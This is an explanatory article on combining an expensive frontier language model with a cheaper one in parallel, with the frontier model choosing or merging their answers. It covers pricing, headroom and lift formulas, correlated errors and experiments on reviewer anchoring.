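# Running a Frontier Model and a Cheaper Model in Parallel, with the Frontier Model Deciding Between Their Outputs

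## What the arrangement is and how it differs from routing, cascading and voting

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that sell access to them offer many models at very different prices, and software developers often combine two or more. One way to do this is to send the same task to an expensive model and a cheap one at the same time. The expensive model then reads both answers and picks one, corrects one, or combines them into a new one.

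The *frontier model* is the stronger and more expensive of the pair. The *cheaper model* is defined only by its lower price per unit of text. It is usually, but not always, less accurate. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of 100 competition programming problems, while the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99.

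### One request from start to finish

One example question in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) is how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, one for each prime whose square is below 1,000. The software that runs the arrangement sends this question, the *prompt*, to both models at once, and neither sees the other's work. The frontier model might reply 11, while the cheaper model misses the prime 31 and replies 10. Each complete answer, including its working, is a *candidate*.

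The software then sends the frontier model a second prompt containing the question, both candidates and an instruction to decide on a final answer. This step is called *adjudication*. It is *selection* if the frontier model must return one of the candidates unchanged, and *merging* if it may write a new answer from the two. The user receives only the final answer and may not know that there were two candidates.

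The frontier model writes one of the two answers in its first call and chooses between them in its second. It has no memory of writing its own answer, because it works only from the text in its prompt, where that answer is just one of the two texts.

In the judge-only variant, two or more cheaper models write the candidates, and the frontier model picks or merges them without having answered first. This is easy to confuse with the version in which the frontier model also answers, because the last step looks the same. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* reports that OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, has tried both. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered alongside two rivals and then wrote the final answer, and in another it only merged the answers of three cheaper models. The judge-only version saves a frontier call but lacks the frontier model's independent answer, which is the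 baseline to beat, so good results for one version don't carry over to the other.

### Tokens, prices and accuracy

Providers charge by the *token*, a chunk of text that is often a bit shorter than a word. They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a customer sends. Anthropic lists its Mythos 5.1 model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In the price list that Yang and colleagues used, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.30 and $1.20. Opus therefore costs about 13 times as much as Flash for input and about 17 times as much for output.

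Most of the output may be text that the customer never sees. Many current models write out long working before they answer, in what are called *reasoning tokens*. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide explains that these tokens are hidden from the customer but are billed and take up room in the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, counts 3,000 reasoning tokens plus a 300-token answer as about 3,300 billable output tokens. That output costs 6.6 cents at the Opus 5.5 price, including 6 cents for the reasoning tokens, and 0.4 cents at the Flash price.

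Because models differ in how long they reason, a low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per task. The output price of GLM-5, another of the low-priced models that Yang and colleagues tested, is less than a sixth of Opus 5.5's. But GLM-5 wrote so much more that it cost 17.5 cents per mathematics problem, compared with 10.3 cents for Opus, and it solved 65% of the problems, compared with 95% for Opus.

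A model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities. This is called *sampling*, and it can produce different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Setting it to zero does not always remove the variation, as *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) notes about GPT-4. *Accuracy* is the share of tasks on which a model, or a whole arrangement, gives the right answer. It applies only where someone can mark answers right or wrong. For essays and research reports, testers instead use ratings or measure how often a judge prefers one text to another.

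### Five neighbouring arrangements

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of combining models by whether the combining happens before any model has run, while the models are generating output, or after they have finished. Adjudication falls in the last group. The methods people most often confuse with it differ mainly in what information is available to the deciding step and how often they call the frontier model.

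| Arrangement | What the deciding step has in view | Frontier-model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Router | the prompt | none or one |
| Cascade | the prompt and the cheaper model's answer | none or one |
| Review by the frontier model | the prompt and the cheaper model's answer | one |
| Voting among several models | the answers, usually only their final results | one, if it is among the voters |
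| Repeated sampling of the frontier model | several answers from the same model | one per sample, plus one if it also chooses |
| Both models in parallel, frontier model decides | the prompt and both candidates | two |

A *router* picks a model before any answer exists. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, define routing as a single decision that maps each query to one model from a pool. In Ding and colleagues' version, a small classifier estimates from the query how likely the small model is to do about as well as the large one, and the query then goes to only one of them. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) points out that such routers depend heavily on training questions with known answers or ratings.

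A *cascade* starts with the cheap model and calls the more expensive one only if the cheap answer looks doubtful. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, a small scoring model gives each answer a reliability score between 0 and 1. For a task about gold prices in news headlines, the system learned to accept the answer of GPT-J, a very cheap model, if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L and accepted that model's answer if it scored above 0.37. It called GPT-4 only if both answers scored too low. An accepted cheap answer goes straight to the user without any review by the frontier model.

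Routers and cascades mainly exist to avoid frontier calls, so one succeeds if it matches the frontier model's quality at lower cost. The parallel arrangement calls the frontier model on every task, then calls it again to adjudicate unless some rule skips that step. It therefore costs more than using the frontier model alone, and it fails if it only matches that model's quality.

In *review*, one model reads another's answer and keeps or corrects it. This resembles adjudication, except that the reviewer has no independent answer of its own to compare. Zhang and Shrestha gave the divisor question to two small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, answered 11, which is correct. But when Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama's answer, it worked out the correct bound, 31.62, then copied the list that stopped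 at 29 and answered 10. In the parallel arrangement, Qwen3-8B's answer of 11 is recorded before any model reads Llama's answer, so the judge has the correct answer available, though it may still choose wrongly.

*Voting* returns the most common answer, which is simple when answers are short and comparable. *Smoothie* (Guha, Chen and colleagues) extends the idea to open-ended text by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and favouring the models whose answers lie closest to the rest. With only two candidates, the answers either agree or tie. Yang and colleagues gave ties to the earlier answer, and under that rule a two-way vote can never improve on the first answer. Choosing between two different answers requires a judge or outside evidence, such as a test that a program must pass.

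In *repeated sampling*, one model answers the same prompt several times, and a vote, a set of tests or a model then selects the answer. This is probably the most awkward alternative to compare with the parallel arrangement, because a frontier model given a second try will sometimes correct a mistake by luck. An improvement that seems to come from the second model might therefore come from the second attempt.

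### Where the idea came from

The ideas behind this arrangement appeared within about a year. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published their cascade in May 2023, when the prices of commercial models already differed by a factor of a hundred or more. *LLM-Blender* (2023), by Jiang, Ren and Lin, followed a month later and ran models in parallel. They had noticed that the best of eleven open models ranked first on only 21% of 5,000 instructions. Their system collected an answer from every model, compared the answers in pairs with a trained ranker, and passed the top three to a second trained model that fused them. The ranker and the fuser were much smaller models and were not among those that supplied the answers.

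*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) replaced the trained parts with ordinary prompts. Models called *proposers* write answers, and models called *aggregators* read those answers and write a better one, over several rounds. One model can do both. In the standard setup, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat was one of the proposers and also wrote the final answer, which makes this an early case of a model judging answers that include its own. In another setup, GPT-4o only aggregated.

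The original Mixture-of-Agents paper reported that models wrote better answers after seeing other models' answers, even when those answers were worse than what the model could produce alone. This is the strongest early support for adding a cheaper model, but *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) soon questioned whether mixing different models is beneficial at all. It proposed Self-MoA, which draws all the answers from the single best model. According to *When to Ensemble* (2025), Self-MoA did better than the mixture in some cases.

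### Two reasons to expect a gain

The first is that different models make mistakes on different items. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right on about 6% of the gold-price headlines, although GPT-J cost less than a hundredth as much per input token. On 13% of all items in a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-3 was right. These figures are the most that accuracy could improve over GPT-4 alone, and reaching them would require picking the right answer every time.

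They are also figures from 2023, and the overlap in errors may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that 98.4% must be luck, since fifteen tries at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. Still, a judge that reads the answers could do better than a vote that only counts them.

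The second reason is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Wei also lists tasks where checking is no easier, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and tasks where it is harder, such as writing an essay, which can take less time than fact-checking it.

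The advantage seems real for hard mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. When checking whole solutions, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, where guessing gives 50%. The weaker checkers in the same test did badly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

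The parallel arrangement depends on which errors the judge can catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as checkers of one another's answers and found that weak models' errors are easier to detect than strong models' errors, and that checkers recognise correct answers less reliably on hard problems. The cheaper model can only help on tasks where the frontier model's candidate is wrong. If these findings hold for today's frontier models, those cases are hard to judge, because the judge has to reject a strong model's error and accept a correct answer to a problem it has just failed. The cheaper model's errors are easier to spot, but spotting them mostly protects an answer that the frontier model already had right.

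The test of this arrangement is whether it returns a correct answer more often than the frontier model does alone, because the frontier model's own answer already exists, and the user has paid for it, by the time adjudication starts. Comparing the result with the weaker model instead can be misleading. In the mathematics test by Zhang and Shrestha, having Qwen3-8B review Llama-3.1-8B's answers raised accuracy by 33.2 points over Llama alone, but Qwen3-8B answering by itself scored 6.4 points higher than the reviewed answers. That test measured review, and selection between independent candidates may well do better, but the same comparison applies.

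## Measuring how much a cheaper model could add

A few hundred tasks with known answers are enough to make a first estimate of what the cheaper model could add, without building the adjudication step. The tester runs both models separately on every task, with the prompts and tools they would have in real use, and marks each answer right or wrong. Each task then falls into one of four cells, depending on which models were right. The table shows these cells for a frontier model with 90% accuracy and a cheaper model with 80%, when only the cheaper model is right on 4% of tasks.

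| | Cheaper model right | Cheaper model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model right | 76% | 14% |
| Frontier model wrong | 4% | 6% |

The 4% is the *headroom*, h. These are the only tasks where picking the cheaper model's answer corrects a wrong result. The 14% is the *damage pool*, d, where the same choice makes a right result wrong.

### When selection produces a gain

The frontier model's accuracy is the both-right share plus d. The cheaper model's accuracy is the both-right share plus h. Subtracting one from the other gives the *accuracy gap*, Δ = d − h, and therefore

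d = h + Δ

This identity comes from *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) and requires no assumptions about the models. If the frontier model is 10 percentage points more accurate, the most accuracy that choosing between the two outputs could lose, compared with using the frontier model alone, is always 10 points more than the most it could gain.

In selection, the judge's choice makes no difference where both candidates are right or both are wrong. The *rescue rate*, α, is the share of the headroom where the judge picks the cheaper model's correct answer. The *damage rate*, γ, is the share of the damage pool where it picks the cheaper model's wrong answer. The *lift*, meaning the accuracy of the whole arrangement minus that of the frontier model alone, is then

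lift = αh − γd

Replacing d with h + Δ shows when the lift is positive:

α/γ > 1 + Δ/h

In the example the right-hand side is 1 + 10/4, so the judge's rescue rate must be more than 3.5 times its damage rate. A perfect judge would add 4 points. A judge with a rescue rate of 60% gains 2.4 points in the headroom. If its damage rate is 10%, it loses 1.4 points in the damage pool and ends up 1.0 point ahead. If its damage rate is 22%, it loses 3.1 points and ends 0.7 points behind. It breaks even at a damage rate of about 17%.

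A judge can cause a loss like this even when it picks the right answer most of the time. In the example, exactly one model is right on 18% of the tasks. On those tasks, the judge with the 22% damage rate picks the right answer 74% of the time, while always keeping the frontier model's answer would be right 78% of the time. Compared with always keeping the frontier model's answer, choosing by coin flip would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, half the accuracy gap between the two models.

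When the cheaper model is more accurate, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was in the programming test mentioned earlier, Δ is negative and the required ratio falls below 1. Even choosing between the two outputs by coin flip would then be more accurate than using the frontier model alone. Sending everything to the cheaper model would be more accurate than the coin flip and cost far less.

### What merging changes

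Merging can also change the results in the other two cells. It can repair a task that both models got wrong, for instance by taking a sound method from one candidate and a correct figure from the other. It can also spoil a task that both got right, by adding an error in the rewriting. If z is the both-wrong share, c the both-right share, β the repair rate and κ the spoiling rate, the full formula is

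lift = αh − γd + βz − κc

In the example, repairing 10% of the both-wrong tasks adds 0.6 points. Spoiling 1% of the both-right tasks subtracts almost 0.8 points, because that cell is much larger. In Ali's experiments, which combined models by voting, each of the two extra terms averaged below 0.12 points. A model that rewrites answers can change them in more ways than a vote can, so a tester should check all four cells before assuming these terms are as small for merging.

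### Getting numbers worth trusting

A headroom of 4% is only 12 tasks out of 300. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%, so with a 10-point gap the required ratio could be anywhere from 6 down to 2.4. A sample of this size can show that a cheaper model has almost nothing to add, but not which of two decent ones would add more.

Marking errors can also make the headroom look larger than it is. If a marking program wrongly fails some of the frontier model's correct answers, those tasks look like chances for the cheaper model to help. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) first graded answers with a program that looked for the first answer letter in the text. The program misjudged wordy models, and its score for Llama-4-Maverick was off by 26 percentage points.

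Measured headroom also depends on the format of the questions. Chen put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to a pool of models as multiple choice and then as free response. At least one model was right on every multiple-choice question, but every model was wrong on 10 of the free-response versions. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. A cheaper model that guesses among four options will be right on about a quarter of the frontier model's errors, which gives 2.5 points of headroom over a frontier model with 90% accuracy. A judge will struggle to gain those points, because the reasoning behind a lucky guess is no better than the reasoning behind an unlucky one. It is therefore safer to measure headroom in the format that users will see.

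Unlabelled tasks can give an upper limit on how much the cheaper model could add. On tasks with a single right answer, the two models must disagree wherever only the cheaper one is right. If they disagree on 3% of past requests, the headroom is at most 3%, and there may be no point in labelling anything. A disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that patterns of agreement can reveal how reliable each model is without labels, but its guarantee requires at least three models.

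### Testing the formula on real pairs

Ali tested the formula on ten open-weight models of similar size, which make 45 pairs. Each model answered every question 24 times. Ali combined the answers from each pair in a weighted vote, which in the main setting gave the more accurate model 60% of the weight and the other 40%. Ali measured lift against a vote among the stronger model's own 24 answers, so a gain could not come just from asking the stronger model repeatedly.

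Ali used three datasets. Two consisted of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with 3,000 taken from SuperGPQA and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. The third had 98 questions about digital forensics, which the models answered by using software tools to examine disk images and recordings of network traffic. The last three columns of the table show how much of the variation in lift across pairs each measure explains.

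| Dataset | Pairs that gained | Raw correlation | Adjusted correlation | Gap and headroom together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 20 of 45 | 0% | 67% | 71% |
| GPQA Diamond | 11 of 45 | 1% | 18% | 28% |
| Digital forensics | 7 of 45 | 8% | 8% | 73% |

Most pairs lost accuracy. On SuperGPQA, the vote kept an average of 34% of the correct answers that only the weaker model gave (the headroom) and lost 17% of those that only the stronger model gave, a ratio of about 2. At those rates, a pair gains only if its headroom is at least roughly as large as the accuracy gap between its models. Magistral-Small and MedGemma-27B gained the most, 2.7 points, and were two of the weakest models in the set, with accuracies of 47.4% and 46.7%.

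Pairing the two most accurate models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, gained 1.5 points on SuperGPQA. On GPQA Diamond, giving the second model any weight made the result worse. On the forensic questions, this pair had a headroom of 2.6 points and a gap of 8.7, so it needed a ratio of about 4.4. It lost half a point in the main setting, although 98 questions is a small sample for judging any one pair. The average forensic pair lost 3.5 points.

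### Why raw correlation predicts so little

People often judge a pair by the *raw correlation*, φ, between the two models' records of right and wrong answers. It is 0 when the models' errors are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same tasks. A low value can mean that the models have different strengths, or only that one is much worse. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other half the time, φ is below 1 even if the weaker model never solves a task that the better one misses.

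All three pairs below have a frontier model with 90% accuracy and a raw correlation of 0.33.

| Cheaper model's accuracy | Adjusted correlation | Headroom | Damage pool | α/γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 4% | 14% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% | 40% | no ratio is enough |

The *accuracy-adjusted correlation*, φ_adj, divides the raw correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. With p for the frontier model's accuracy and q for the cheaper model's, Ali shows that

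h = q(1 − p)(1 − φ_adj)

If the two models' errors were independent, the headroom would be q(1 − p), which is 8% in the 90/80 example. The actual headroom is half that, so φ_adj is 0.5. Ali's pairs had φ_adj values from 0.48 to 0.78 on SuperGPQA, so their headroom was between about a fifth and a half of what independent errors would give.

The headroom is also called the *oracle ceiling*, the accuracy gain from a selector that always picks correctly. It cannot exceed the smaller of the frontier model's error rate and the cheaper model's accuracy. If the two models' average accuracy stays fixed, each extra point of gap between their accuracies lowers that limit by half a point.

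Even the adjusted correlation predicted poorly outside SuperGPQA because it leaves out the gap. Ali's best all-round predictor was the lift formula, calculated from each pair's headroom and gap, with the rescue and damage rates fixed at their SuperGPQA averages. It ranked the forensic pairs well but the GPQA Diamond pairs only moderately well.

Ali tested votes, so applying the formula to a model acting as judge extrapolates from those results. The formula still holds, because it is an identity that only sorts outcomes into cells, but the rates of 34% and 17% don't carry over and have to be measured on the actual judge. A judge's rates could be much better or much worse, and they will probably vary with the difficulty of the tasks. Ali also didn't test any pair that combined a frontier model with a much cheaper one.

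### How often models share errors

Models from different companies give the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models from one public leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

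These agreement rates describe the both-wrong cell, so they do not directly reduce the headroom. They do limit what merging can repair, because the judge cannot detect an error by comparing two wrong answers that match.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 130 models and also found that errors overlap more as models improve, even when the models come from different developers. The comparison adjusted for accuracy, which matters because two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would still be both right or both wrong on 82% of tasks.

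Models also make correlated errors outside multiple-choice questions. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by different models fail the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote of five programs captured less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting may exaggerate the problem somewhat, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

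Some headroom remains even among strong models. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the best of three models scored 88.4%, while choosing the best of the three answers to each question would have scored 92.8%. Chen's pool of 15 models had 4.4 points of headroom over its best member on a mix of easier benchmarks and 12.0 points on a harder one. These figures are upper limits for whole pools, so a single partner model would add less.

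Picking the correct answer is harder than showing that at least one model produced it. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) studied seven mostly older models in *Wavering Oracles*. The best model was right 95.3% of the time, and at least one of the seven was right 99.8% of the time. A selector that weighted each model by its past reliability in the subject reached 96.2%, only 0.9 points above the best model.

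Error correlations also show how much headroom a second answer from the frontier model would provide without the cheaper model. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports 0.68 and 0.40 for a similar comparison. At 90% accuracy, Chen's figures imply a headroom of 1.8% for a second answer from the same model and 5.2% for an answer from a different, equally accurate model.

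So a different model adds more than a second try does, provided it is about as good. A weaker model loses much of that advantage. In the 90/80 example, a judge with rescue and damage rates of 60% and 10% gains 1.0 point from the cheaper model. With the same rates, it would gain 0.9 points from a second frontier answer, which has less headroom but no accuracy gap. Those rates may well differ between the two cases, but the gains are close enough that it makes sense to run the frontier model twice on the labelled tasks and fill in the same four cells for its two runs.

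### Choosing the partner

Written as (α − γ)h − γΔ, the formula can be used to rank candidate partners by their headroom h and gap Δ. With a 60% rescue rate and a 10% damage rate, each point of headroom adds 0.5 points of lift and each point of gap subtracts 0.1. With a 22% damage rate, the figures are 0.38 and 0.22, so a judge with a higher damage rate needs a partner much closer to the frontier model in accuracy.

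Headroom alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose another cheap model has 70% accuracy and a headroom of 5%, one point more than in the example. With the better judge, it would add only 0.5 points because its damage pool is 25%.

*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (Kotte, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on how to choose the second model. Its experiments used taggers, models that label words in a sentence, such as the names of people and places. The second model helped decide which of the first model's outputs a person should check. Choosing the second model that was most often right on the first model's errors gave 82% of the gain from the best possible choice. Choosing by overall accuracy gave about 70%, no better than picking at random. The benefit also depended heavily on which model came first. On one dataset, a Gemma tagger helped an XLM-R tagger four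 times as much as XLM-R helped Gemma.

The second model in Kotte's setup never replaces the first model's labels, so it cannot make a correct label wrong. A judge that selects between answers can introduce such errors, so the measurement must also account for the accuracy gap between the two models. Kotte's method also needs about 100 labelled errors from the first model, or about 1,000 labelled tasks if that model is right 90% of the time.

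When several models' answers are combined into one, accuracy seems to matter more. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) formed teams of three from eleven small open-weight models. Random teams averaged about 71.9%, teams chosen for accuracy reached 74.7%, and teams chosen for both accuracy and different mistakes reached 75.5%. Chen tried every possible trio from the pool of 15, without matching them for accuracy. On average, the trios' majority votes scored 10 points below their best member on the harder benchmark and 2 points below on the easier ones.

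A sensible approach is to shortlist models whose accuracy on the actual tasks is close to the frontier model's, then prefer the one that is right most often where the frontier model is wrong. Size and price are poor substitutes for measured accuracy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had models judge 300 claims against supplied evidence, and a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 of them, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156.

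Whether two models come from the same developer is only a rough guide to whether their mistakes will differ. On the easier benchmarks in Chen's data, the error correlation was 0.53 between models in the same developer's family and 0.46 between models in different families. On the harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Pavlíček and colleagues also had one model audit evidence proposed by other models. Using an auditor from another family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a separate judge.

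The models' own writing may be slightly more informative. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which reveals shared patterns in the text. Across 703 pairs, those with the least similar patterns shared about half as many errors beyond chance as those with the most similar. The link was modest after controlling for capability and meaning, so this comparison can help narrow a list of candidate models but cannot replace the four-cell count. Without labelled tasks, a model of similar accuracy from another developer is a reasonable default, mainly because it avoids the frontier model's closest relatives.

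## Choosing what the frontier model sees and returns

After picking the two models, a developer must decide what the frontier model reads before it settles on an answer, and whether it returns one of the candidates or writes a new answer. In the simplest design, plain review, the frontier model reads only the cheaper model's answer. In a variant, the developer instructs it to write its own answer before considering the other one, within a single call. In the full parallel arrangement, it answers alone and then reads both candidates in a second call. Alternatively, a rule outside the model can pick between the two independent answers, leaving the frontier model out of the decision.

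Zhang and Shrestha tested all four designs on 12 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). They formed 48 pairs, 12 in each of four domains, and used 2,500 mathematics problems, 2,500 knowledge questions, 832 programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions. Programs graded every answer. Either model in a pair could review the other, giving 96 review directions. In the results below, the stronger model of each pair stands in for the frontier model, although none of the 12 is a frontier model.

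Across 48 model pairs, with each model reviewing the other's answers, review beat the stronger model working alone in 9 of 96 cases. In eight of those nine, the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, the reverse of the setup considered here. When the stronger model reviewed, it beat its own solo accuracy in one of the 48 pairs and averaged 3.1 points below it. A small classifier trained to pick between the two models' independent answers scored 1.2 points above the stronger model, and JEV, a commercial classifier that reads both texts, gained more.

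Review was also the more expensive option. Zhang and Shrestha measured cost as a model's size times the tokens it read and wrote. Compared with the stronger model alone, review cost 2.8 times as much when the stronger model reviewed and 2.6 times as much when the weaker one did, while selection cost 1.9 times as much. A reviewer has to read the other model's whole answer and still writes about as much as it would alone. If output tokens count four times as much as input tokens, which is closer to commercial pricing, the three figures become 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9.

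The 1.9 figure would be much lower for a frontier model with a far cheaper partner. If the partner costs a tenth as much per task, two independent answers cost 1.1 times as much as the frontier model alone. In these pairs, the weaker model was sometimes the larger one. For example, Mistral-Small-24B scored 13 points below Qwen3-4B in mathematics.

### Verification and capability transfer

Many studies of review compare the final answer with the first model's answer. By that measure, the stronger reviewers raised the weaker models' accuracy by 7.6 points on average. Zhang and Shrestha distinguish gains from *verification*, which adds accuracy beyond what either model has alone, from gains from *capability transfer*, in which a stronger reviewer supplies answers it would have given anyway. The reviewers added 8.4 points on questions they could already solve alone, lost 1.8 points on questions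 only the weaker model had solved, and gained 0.9 on the rest. Almost all of the improvement was therefore capability transfer, which is no benefit to someone who would otherwise have called the stronger model.

The same results look quite different when compared with the stronger model alone. The table sorts the questions into the previous section's four cells and shows the outcome of the stronger model's review.

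| Who was right alone | Share of questions | What review did | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weaker model | 7.6% | kept its right answer on 5.8% | +5.8 |
| Only the stronger model | 18.2% | lost its right answer on 9.8% | −9.8 |
| Neither model | 32.0% | repaired 2.9% | +2.9 |
| Both models | 42.3% | spoiled 1.9% | −1.9 |

The reviewers had a high rescue rate, 76%, but their damage rate was 54%. The ratio of rescue rate to damage rate was therefore only 1.4, and these pairs needed about 2.4 to break even on the first two rows. The repairs in the third row offset only part of the loss.

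### Anchoring on the other model's answer

A damage rate of 54% means that the stronger model lost more than half of the right answers that it alone would have found. Zhang and Shrestha attribute this to *anchoring*, the tendency to follow an answer given in the prompt. Their example is the divisor question from the first section, where Qwen3-8B copied Llama's incomplete list of primes. When stronger reviewers lost a right answer, they gave the weaker model's wrong answer instead 53% of the time, averaged across the pairs.

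A second pass alone did not lower Qwen3-8B's score in a test by Zhang and Shrestha. They showed reviewers their own earlier answers, using the same prompt as for another model's answers. Qwen3-8B got 783 of 1,000 mathematics problems right alone, 788 after reviewing its own answers and 743 after reviewing Ministral-8B's. Of the 254 problems that Qwen3-8B had first got right and Ministral-8B had got wrong, it kept the right answer on 253 when it reviewed its own answers and on 157 when it reviewed Ministral-8B's.

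They then repeated the control on more models. On mathematics questions that only the reviewer had answered correctly, it kept the right answer 99.8% of the time when reviewing its own work and 65% when reviewing the other model's. On knowledge questions, the figures were 91% and 44%. Models may favour their own writing, which could inflate the self-review figures, but in both conditions the reviewer mostly kept whatever answer it was shown.

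Stronger reviewers kept 60% of their own right answers to the end when the two models were at least 14 points apart, compared with 33% in closer pairs. This complicates the choice of partner, because the lift condition favours a cheaper model close to the frontier model in accuracy, and such models' wrong answers seem to be the most persuasive. The length of the other model's answer and the confidence of its token probabilities made no clear difference. Reviewers lost more right answers on questions where their own solutions had been long.

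These models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and reasoning seems to weaken the anchoring effect of the other model's answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B solved 482 of 500 mathematics problems alone, up from 414. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it stayed right on 93% of the problems that it had solved and Llama had missed, up from 77%. It gave Llama's answer on only 3 of the 18 that it got wrong after review. Its final accuracy was still 2.8 points below its accuracy alone. It did worse when it reviewed answers that Qwen3-32B had written without extended reasoning. Although Qwen3-8B with reasoning was the more accurate of the two, it got 21 of the 64 problems that only it had solved wrong after review, and gave Qwen3-32B's wrong answer on 14 of them.

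### Committing to an answer within one call

An obvious fix is to tell the reviewer to solve the task first. Zhang and Shrestha tried this in four review directions. They instructed the model to work independently, write its answer on a separate line, and only then read the proposed solution, which could be right or wrong. They also dropped the earlier instruction to retain a correct solution. That instruction might have made the other model's answer the default.

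It didn't help. Reviewers kept 55% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the ordinary review prompt. In the two directions where the stronger model reviewed, the results were 9.2 and 5.4 points below that model alone, compared with 6.8 and 7.8 points below with ordinary review.

The problem arose before the comparison step, because the other model's solution was already in the prompt when the reviewer was supposed to be working alone. On the knowledge questions, the reviewer's committed answer matched the answer it gave without seeing the other solution only about two-thirds of the time. Across all four directions, when the two differed, the committed answer was the other model's more than half the time. In mathematics, the models often skipped the commitment line. The comparison itself was reliable when the committed answer was right and the other model's was wrong,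 with the reviewer keeping its own answer in 143 of 144 such cases.

Telling the frontier model to ignore the cheaper model's answer doesn't remove that answer's influence, so the software has to withhold it until the frontier model has finished its own. The parallel arrangement does this by default. Even when the frontier model commits to its own answer independently, its decision is only as good as that answer, as Gozel (2026) found in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*.

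### Showing both answers in a third call

A further check in Zhang and Shrestha's appendix comes closest to measuring the full parallel arrangement. After both models had answered alone, one of them received the question again with both responses, labelled only Response A and Response B. It was prompted to identify which response, if either, gave the correct answer and to write a complete final solution.

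The test used held-out mathematics and knowledge questions from 24 model pairs, keeping only those that exactly one model in the pair had answered correctly. This gave 9,653 cases with the stronger model deciding, and the two responses were presented in both orders.

| Method, on questions that exactly one model got right | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 73.2% |
| Stronger model reviews the weaker model's answer | 56.4% |
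| Stronger model sees both answers, its own first | 75.2% |
| Stronger model sees both answers, its own second | 74.2% |
| Trained classifier selects, with no third call | 79.4% |

Putting the stronger model's own answer back in the prompt recovered everything that review had lost and beat the stronger model alone by 2.0 and 1.1 points. These gains are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhang and Shrestha ran the third call only on questions that exactly one model got right, about 27% of the total, so the gain over the full set would be about 0.3 to 0.5 points if the call changed nothing on the other questions. The classifier gained about 1.7 points over the full set with one fewer call.

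Accuracy was much lower when the weaker model decided, at 62.0% or 57.7% depending on the order, so this test at least supports having the stronger model decide.

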